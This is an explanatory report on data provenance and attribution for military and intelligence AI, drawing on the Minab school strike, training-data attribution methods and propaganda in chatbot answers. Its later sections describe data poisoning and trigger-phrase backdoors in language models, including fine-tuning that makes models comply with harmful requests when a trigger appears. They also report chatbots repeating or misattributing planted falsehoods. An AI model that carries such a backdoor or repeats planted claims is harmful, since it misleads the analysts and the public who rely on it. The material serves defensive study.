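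Audits of public training datasets have found that their records are often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. A licence is one of the easier facts to record, so details such as capture dates and labelling methods are probably no more reliable. A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. The restrictions had disappeared from the record as the content moved from source to dataset.

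Purchased data may arrive with its origin removed. A broker can combine location records from many phone apps without telling the buyer which app supplied which record. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2022 that agencies catalogue, as far as feasible, the commercial data they acquire. An agency without such a catalogue may not notice that two of its offices have bought the same data from different resellers.

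Allied services usually protect their sources by removing details that could identify them. In the best-known failure of this kind, which the Silberman-Robb commission examined, German intelligence interviewed an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. It passed his claims about mobile weapons laboratories to the United States but would not let American officers question him. The DIA distributed almost 100 reports from this one man, whose claims were false. An analyst who saw only the reports could easily have overestimated how much evidence there was.

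Synthetic text and images add to the data whose origin nobody has labelled. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found text from US military websites in C4, a public collection of web text for training language models, along with machine-generated text such as machine translations. A model trained on such text may learn another model's errors. An analyst can likewise count an AI-written news article as a separate source when it only rewrites one that the analyst already has.

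An agency can also lose track of where its data came from when its databases do not share updates. The origin of each item may be on file, but someone reading one database does not see a correction made in another. Investigators reportedly found this problem in the records on the school in Minab.

### Content credentials for images and video

Content credentials are an attempt to keep the record attached to the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. It works in four steps:

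1. A camera or program writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as the device, the time and whether AI generated the content.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and puts this in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links that key to the maker or publisher.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone edits the file with a compatible program, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

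An analyst can detect a change to a signed image. But anyone can remove an image's manifest, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a missing credential is not evidence of forgery. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen, so an image with a valid credential may still show something false.

Adoption of content credentials is growing but uneven. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the UK published guidance that encouraged organisations to use them. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released later that year, signs photographs taken with its camera app. In September 2025, however, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken. The following month, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight social platforms.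 Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. Many images that intelligence analysts collect from social media will therefore have no usable credential, even if the original file had one. Informants may also have good reason to remove a credential that could identify them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls vary. Bloomberg's reconstruction, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168. Figures attributed to Iranian authorities also differ, from "156 or higher" in Tehran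 Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* to at least 175 in a March statement by Human Rights Watch (2026). Bloomberg counts two missiles on the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three on the compound. Both counts could be right if one missile landed elsewhere in the compound.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the Iran school strike. In October an official called the investigation ongoing, although other officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the US midterm elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not officially explained the strike. A House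 bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon considers the investigation incomplete.

The main published official finding is from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Accounts of what happened inside the US targeting system come from anonymous officials. The first appeared in The New York Times (2026), which reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible. Bloomberg gave more detail in June, in an article that the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

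| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall appears between the school and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images |
| By 2018 | Separate entrances, painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Anonymous sources on the inquiry |
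| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times but nobody updates the database | Anonymous sources on the inquiry |
| Before the strike | The site enters Maven, still classified as a Guard facility, and becomes a recommended target for the first day | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
| September 2026 | The UN mission finds that the US did not adequately verify the target | Published UN report |

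The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the image dated from about 2019, when the wall and the play markings were already there. Old imagery alone would then not explain the error, because a careful look at the image should have raised doubts. The school also had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The database behind the classification was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Pentagon created in the 1980s and which often relies on staff to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, would automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the move to MARS is years late. According to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April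 2026, the authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB, which is also the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A missed update can therefore leave a school classified as a target and keep it off the no-strike list.

Analysts record remarks about images in at least two other systems that have historically had no link to MIDB. A remark in one of them reaches the targeting database only if someone copies it across. Updating the entries is also slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff set out to update several thousand old targets and took more than a year to update the most important information alone. By comparison, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours.

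US doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to omit vetting for the first day of a campaign. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, did review targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

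### People, stale data and Maven

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor three weeks after the strike, reports the view of former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, which people had selected in advance from intelligence and satellite images and kept on a list built up over decades. In their view, the fault lay with the people who missed the changes or failed to record them, because AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can search far more information than people can. That is plausible for a school with a website, but nobody has tested it, and no published account mentions a warning from the AI-enabled system that Centcom was using.

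The officials Bloomberg interviewed in September agreed that the data was out of date, but also blamed overreliance on AI. Maven had cut the time staff needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. That expectation could have led people to check less carefully themselves.

In Bloomberg's September account, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of the software. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Another person said that, after the strike, Palantir added a function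 to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the February version lacked such a check, but not that Palantir had promised one.

Accounts are also inconsistent about what the language model inside Maven did. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as summarising documents, Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the entry for Minab.

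Both explanations may be correct. People, not AI, created the wrong classification and left it uncorrected for years. Overreliance on Maven would help explain why nobody found the error in February, along with the shortage of time and the loss of staff who assess risks to civilians. Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team for that work from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The evidence for overreliance is weaker than the evidence for stale data because it comes from anonymous descriptions of an unreleased report, whereas anyone with the satellite images can see that the classification was out of date.

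The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the classification stayed high as the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If they all relied on the same database entry, their agreement was another case of counting one source several times.

### Custody and change, not truth or currency

With a complete PROV record for the MIDB entry for Minab, a reviewer could have seen who classified the site as a naval facility, which image they used, and when someone last changed the entry. A digital signature could have proved that nobody had tampered with it since. All of this information could have been accurate even though the classification was wrong and the building was full of children.

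The record would have shown how old the evidence was, but age alone does not determine whether an entry is still correct. An entry for a runway may still be accurate after ten years, but one for a mobile launcher may be wrong within a week because the launcher has moved. If reviewers never obtained a new image, a log of their repeated reviews can make an old judgment look better tested than it is.

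A link between the 2019 remark and the targeting entry would have been more useful. Software like the Australian and US prototype could have followed it from the remark to the entry and warned everyone whose plans depended on the classification. Someone would still have had to check whether the analyst was right, by looking at a current image or searching for the school online.

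## Finding the training data behind an output

An analyst could not use even a perfect provenance record of the detector's training, with the source, date and labeller of each of a million images, to find out which images led to the score of 0.83 for Building 14. Training adjusts the same parameters (the numbers stored in the network, also called weights) a little in response to every image, so a PROV graph would show the detector as derived from all million. According to that graph, withdrawing any one image would leave the detector with no support, although training without that image would usually produce almost the same detector.

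Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples affected a given output. Most methods define an example's effect as how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that example.

### Retraining without the example

The direct way to find the training data behind an output is to remove examples, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Suppose a detector is small enough to retrain by hand because it has only one parameter, its score for any building with a wide loading door. The developer trains it on six images of such buildings, five labelled "missile store" (1) and one labelled "other" (0). Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the labels, so the score becomes their average, 5/6. But one of the five "missile stores" is a mislabelled food warehouse.

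| Change to the training set | Score for a new building with a wide door |
|---|---|
| None | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Remove the mislabelled food warehouse | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Remove a real missile store | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Remove the image labelled "other" | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Correct the food warehouse's label | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Removing the mislabelled image lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.80, but so does removing any one image of a real missile store. Attribution can therefore give a reviewer a short list of images to check, but it can't show which label is wrong.

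Removing one example at a time also misses the combined effect of duplicates. Suppose the training set is ten times as large and includes ten photographs of the same food warehouse, all mislabelled. Removing one lowers the score by 0.003, but removing all ten lowers it by 0.033.

For a real detector, testing a million images this way would take a million training runs. Even that would not be enough, because training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same images produce different models. The effect of removing one example can be smaller than this random variation. To measure that effect, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of only 1,024 and repeated each removal with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). With one run per seed on the full set for comparison, that makes 2,550 training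 runs.

Averaging over models trained with different random seeds shows how a new model would turn out, but an investigator usually wants to know about the particular model that raised the alert. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates these two questions and answers the one about a particular model by holding the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. A developer can do this only if someone recorded both.

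### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into deep learning from statistics. Their formula gives the change in the model's error on a new image. The version for the score is:

change in score ≈ (1/n) × ∇s(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

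- z is the training image to remove, and n is the number of training images.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, which measures the model's error on z. This gradient is taken with respect to the parameters, whereas a heat map uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. It measures how firmly the training set holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives a small shift where many images hold the parameters firmly and a large shift where few do.
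- ∇s(x) is how the score for the new image x responds to a small change in each parameter.

The last two terms, divided by n, estimate how much the parameters change when z is removed, and ∇s(x) converts that into a change in score.

If the loss for the six images is half the squared error, ∇L(z) for the food warehouse is 0.83 − 1 = −0.17, and H and ∇s(x) are both 1. The estimated change is −0.17/6 = −0.03, which gives a score of 0.81, while retraining gives 0.80. For the image labelled "other", the estimate is 0.97 and retraining gives 1.00. The estimates are slightly off because the formula is exact only for a tiny change in an example's weight, and leaving out one of six images is a larger change than that.

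Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace a model's error to a gap in its training data. They trained the model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children, three of whom had returned. The model was then wrong about many children. For one of these errors, picked at random, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A detector trained on a million desert sites and four forest ones could make similar errors on forest sites.

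The theory is less reliable for large networks because the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which rarely happens in deep learning. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a prediction of retraining without it. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so all practical methods approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used one such approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

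Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how a small change in each training example's weight would have affected the output. It does this by working backwards through every step of the training run, so it doesn't need the Hessian. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the developer has to repeat it for every output.

The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers, so readers should check which convention applies. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a positive score means that the example is harmful and removing it would improve the model.

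### Matching text against the training set

For language models there is a much cheaper approach, which is to search the training text for the words of the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. It works as follows:

1. In advance, software builds an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A search can then find a phrase without reading the whole text.
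2. For each position in the model's response, it finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data.
3. It keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, which are mostly long or contain rare words.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the response.

The index covers 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds. An analyst can open the matching documents and judge the quality of their sources. However, Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

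One reason is that the same words can occur in many places. If a chatbot writes "components of a nuclear weapons programme", a search might return ten news articles that contain the phrase. The model could have learned it from any of them, from thousands of others or from none in particular. Finding the phrase also doesn't explain why the model applied it to a cargo of pumps.

Text matching can also miss a document that shaped an output without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A paraphrased intelligence report would probably cause the same problem.

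A model may be able to answer a factual question correctly without training on the sentences that state the fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It got about 660 right. For each of these, they deleted every sentence they found that mentioned both parts of the fact (such as Warsaw and Poland), along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. The new model got 261 of the 660 wrong but still answered the rest, about 60%, correctly. Their filter missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes guess from related text. Even so, a matching sentence in the training data is weak evidence that the model depended on it.

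### How closely the estimates match retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is how well it predicts the results of retraining. Researchers train models on random subsets of the training data and measure each model's error on a test example. The method's score is the rank correlation between these errors and the ones it predicted. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text.

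| Study | Model and test | Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Image network with 2,616 parameters, one example removed | Influence function | 0.86 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned, 1% of examples removed | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | The same | Two older methods | About 0 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, one example removed | LoRIF, a compressed influence function | 0.40 |
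| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, whole training run | MAGIC, stabilised | 0.17–0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, 100 training steps | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tests removed different amounts of data and Koh and Liang used a different kind of correlation. But the two MAGIC studies suggest that the method works better for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on an existing model), which Ilyas and Engstrom tested, than for training from scratch, which Lee and colleagues tested. When Lee and colleagues applied it over the whole run, the calculation overflowed and gave no usable number for 45% of the text blocks. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed the overflow but left predictions close to chance. When they trained again with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks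 barely correlated with the earlier one (0.09 at most).

Other results on language models are mixed at best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best on all three.

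Repetition is a particular problem for intelligence work, where many documents describe the same event. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them. It found almost none once the training set also contained documents that imitated the question's wording but were about something else. Keyword search did well throughout, though the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

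Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the methods averaging over the whole document when the evidence for a fact is in a few words. When they changed the loss function and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a retraining test on other data, removing the documents that the best method ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 46% with these changes, compared with 30% without them. The methods may therefore improve quickly, but an agency should not rely on one that nobody has tested on data as repetitive as its own.

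Repeated retraining was not feasible for the largest models on which Li and colleagues ran LoRIF, which had 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they checked whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the output more likely. This check can show that the examples push the model towards the output, but not that the output would have been different if the model had been trained without them.

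### Who can run these methods

| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Training data and training code | 2,550 runs to test 50 examples | Li and colleagues |
| Influence function (LoRIF) | Weights and training data | For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, 1,335 GiB of storage and 14 minutes per 1,000 outputs, after one pass through the examples | Li and colleagues |
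| MAGIC | Training data, code and saved states of the training run | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, for each output | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Text matching | Training text | 40 terabytes of fast storage and about 4.5 seconds per response | Liu and colleagues |

All four methods need the training data. A military user who uses a commercial model through a remote service has neither that data nor the weights, so can't use any of the methods. Published weights alone would not be enough, because the user could calculate the gradient for an output but would have no training examples to compare it with. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a way to rank source documents from the text of a response, but it also needs the full collection of candidate documents. If the nuclear claim about the Chinese ship came from the chatbot's training, only the supplier could have searched the training data for its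 origin. The user could still test the inputs, though not the training data, by removing documents from the prompt and asking again.

A contract could require the supplier to run an attribution method on the customer's behalf. The customer would have to trust the result, so the contract should also require the supplier to report how well the method predicted the results of retraining a smaller model of the same kind.

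A military that fine-tunes a model with published weights can trace an output to its own fine-tuning examples, but not to the data the original developer used. Tracing methods have worked best on fine-tuning data. If the original training data is also public, as it is for OLMo, the military can search that too.

A military that trains its own detector can use these methods if it keeps the images, labels, code, random seeds and data order. Image detectors are often small enough to retrain many times, so its engineers could use influence scores to shortlist the training images that may have affected an output, then check the shortlist by retraining without those images. The shortlist can also help them find corrupted examples.

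The engineers would do better to remove whole groups of images than single ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the rankings of single blocks did not carry over to another run, but the patterns for whole types of training data did. When they deleted all the worked examples of arithmetic from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. For Building 14, the engineers could retrain the detector once without a large share of the missile stores in desert, and once without the same number of missile stores chosen at random. If the score fell much further in the first case, the detector had probably relied on the desert.

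## What poisoned data does to the trace

If the detector relies on the desert, that is probably an accident caused by which images the developer could get. An adversary can create the same kind of reliance on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from or consults. It can happen at four points: the training data, the labels people attach to it, the documents a system retrieves, and live inputs such as satellite images and ship-position signals. Some researchers use "poisoning" only for training data, but the reader of an intelligence product has a similar problem in all four cases.

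An innocent error can do as much damage as a deliberate one. The mislabelled food warehouse raised the detector's score whether or not the mislabelling was deliberate, and the public evidence suggests that the database entry for the school in Minab was out of date rather than poisoned. But an adversary can choose the most useful errors and hide them from the checks the defender is known to make.

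| Corrupted data | Invented example | What a faithful explanation shows | What the provenance record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Extra images teach the detector that a roof marking means "missile store" | The marking raised the score | Who supplied each training image, if the developer kept a record |
| Labels | Someone relabels real images of food warehouses as "missile store" | The wide loading door raised the score | A genuine image from a known satellite. The change of label appears only if the record covers labelling |
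| Retrieved documents | A planted article links a shipping company to a nuclear programme | The claim depends on the article | The web address and date, but rarely who wrote the article or which sites copied it |
| Live inputs | An inflatable launcher stands beside Building 14, or a ship transmits a false position | The launcher's shape or the reported position raised the estimate | An unaltered image, or a signal that a known receiver picked up at a known time |

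The explanation is correct in every row. A faithful explanation of a poisoned model describes the model accurately but misleads the analyst about the world. With good data, knowing why the detector gave a score helps an analyst judge whether the building holds missiles, because the patterns in the training images also hold outside them. Poisoning breaks the link between those patterns and the world. The provenance record can also be accurate without helping the analyst, as in the last row, where the deception took place before the satellite or the receiver recorded anything.

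### A detector that learned a planted marking

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images, 1,000 of missile stores and 9,000 of other buildings. A roofing company has painted an orange diamond on 1 per cent of the buildings of each kind, so the diamond appears on 10 missile stores and 90 other buildings. Missile stores make up 10 per cent of both the marked and the unmarked buildings, so the diamond is no evidence of whether a building is a missile store.

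An adversary then gets 200 more images into the set. They show ordinary buildings with the diamond, labelled "missile store". Now 210 of the 300 marked images have that label, or 70%, and the detector learns to treat the diamond as a strong sign. Building 14 happens to have one. Engineers edit some images to see what the diamond does:

| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Building 14 | 0.83 |
| Building 14 with the diamond edited out | 0.15 |
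| A known food warehouse | 0.06 |
| The same warehouse with a diamond added | 0.71 |

A heat map would correctly highlight the diamond, but the analyst could still misinterpret it. Few analysts know what missile units paint on their roofs, so an orange diamond could pass for a unit sign or a hazard warning. The scores cannot show whether the marking is genuine, because a properly trained detector would produce the same scores if missile units really did use orange diamonds.

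The calibration check fails too. If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the images for testing after the false ones arrive, the test set will contain about 30 marked images, 21 of them labelled "missile store". A score of 0.70 for marked buildings will then look calibrated, and an analyst who followed the US scale would write "likely" about buildings that are "very unlikely" to hold missiles.

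The engineers need both halves of the trace to find the cause. They know from the explanation to look for the diamond, so they search the training images for it and sort the results by supplier. If 200 of the 210 marked "missile stores" came from one contractor in the same month, while the 90 other marked buildings came from dozens of sources, the engineers have good reason to remove that contractor's images and retrain. Influence scores could produce a similar shortlist. Without the training images and a record of their suppliers, the engineers would know that the detector relies on the diamond but not why.

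Someone who controls a model's training can also make its explanations misleading, so a reassuring explanation from an untrusted supplier's model is weak evidence.

### How many documents an attacker needs

The 200 false images were about 2% of the training set. Language models learn from billions of documents, and researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a big model, that would be an impractically large amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

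The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. For the two smallest models, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

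A hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Spot checks would rarely find so few. If the documents in that training set averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and someone who read 100,000 at random would have about a one in ten chance of seeing a poisoned one.

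In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A military that fine-tunes a model on its own reports should therefore not assume that a large set of clean reports will offset a few poisoned ones.

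A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. An evaluator could examine the explanations of thousands of ordinary outputs and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor did not affect those outputs.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training meant to make commercial models helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that any user would notice. The study does not show how many documents it would take to make a model misidentify one company's cargo, or whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

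Press accounts sometimes omit these limits. The Czech news article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, from Centrum.cz, reports that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. The study tested a response to a trigger and did not test whether a model would start repeating a false claim.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

Poisoning the documents a chatbot retrieves is easier than poisoning its training data. The attacker only needs to publish a page that the chatbot's search will find, and the page can take effect the same day. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Centrum.cz, the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which no person has ever read. Researchers named this tactic "LLM grooming", but their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks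 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) drew attention to the network with an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reused some of the audit's questions and disputed its conclusion. Three tests followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation, and the study's lead author summarises the results in Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation*. NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published *Russia benefitting from Data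 Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Subject of the questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| Carl Miller | Claims from one Russian operation | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the operation's aim |
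| NPR | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | 6 chatbots, 30 questions each | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | About 70% repeated the claim |

The tests counted different things. In GDI's test, an answer could repeat a claim and also cast doubt on it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or about a third of all its answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 28% and about a fifth. In the Demos test, a further 30.9% of answers discussed the operation's claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that only 52% rebutted the claims directly.

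The choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticised the NewsGuard audit for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, 34 of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, nearly always on a subject so narrow that mainstream outlets had not covered it. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. They concluded that the cause is usually a "data void", a subject on which reliable information is scarce, and found little evidence of successful grooming.

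Their result is good evidence against the idea that Russian propaganda has broadly infected chatbots, though 13 prompts are a small sample. It is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because an adversary can invent an event and be the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially.

Many intelligence questions concern data voids, subjects that few journalists report on, such as the cargo of one ship or who holds a particular village. GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the takeover to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. An analyst's questions are likely to be closer to these than to the better-known stories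 NPR used. GDI's higher error rates are therefore the safer guide, even though it tested only two models and deliberately chose difficult subjects.

A warning in an answer can also be easy to miss. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The answer attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

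Citations may not lead back to a planted source. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to infer some of its sources from the text of its answers. The cited page may also be several steps from the origin. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot that cites one of those articles shows the reader Wikipedia's familiar name instead of the Russian site's. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked Russian plans for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks.

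The Demos researchers counted 437 different links to the operation's content across sites that reinforced one another. An analyst who mistakes such copies for independent sources will badly overestimate a claim's probability. With the figures used earlier for Building 14, three independent reports would raise the probability to 93%, but three copies of one honest report would raise it only to 36%. If the adversary would have published the report whether or not it was true, the probability stays at its starting value of 10%.

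A government can also affect what models learn in training by controlling the press in its own language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries that have little media freedom. The study appears to be *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) cites. An analyst could compare a model's answers to the same question in both languages. The difference would come from the general slant of a large body of text, so the analyst could not trace it to a single document.

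### Demonstrated attacks and known military cases

Researchers have poisoned models in laboratories, and in the propaganda tests false claims reached public chatbots' answers. There is less public evidence of poisoned military systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that corrupting an opponent's data could become a military strategy, but names no confirmed case of an adversary poisoning a military AI system. Its main example is the Chinese ship, which it uses to show the danger of mixing secret and open sources. Press accounts of that episode describe a chatbot's mistake and do not report that anyone planted false information.

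The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep an attack secret, and a successful one might look like an ordinary model error.

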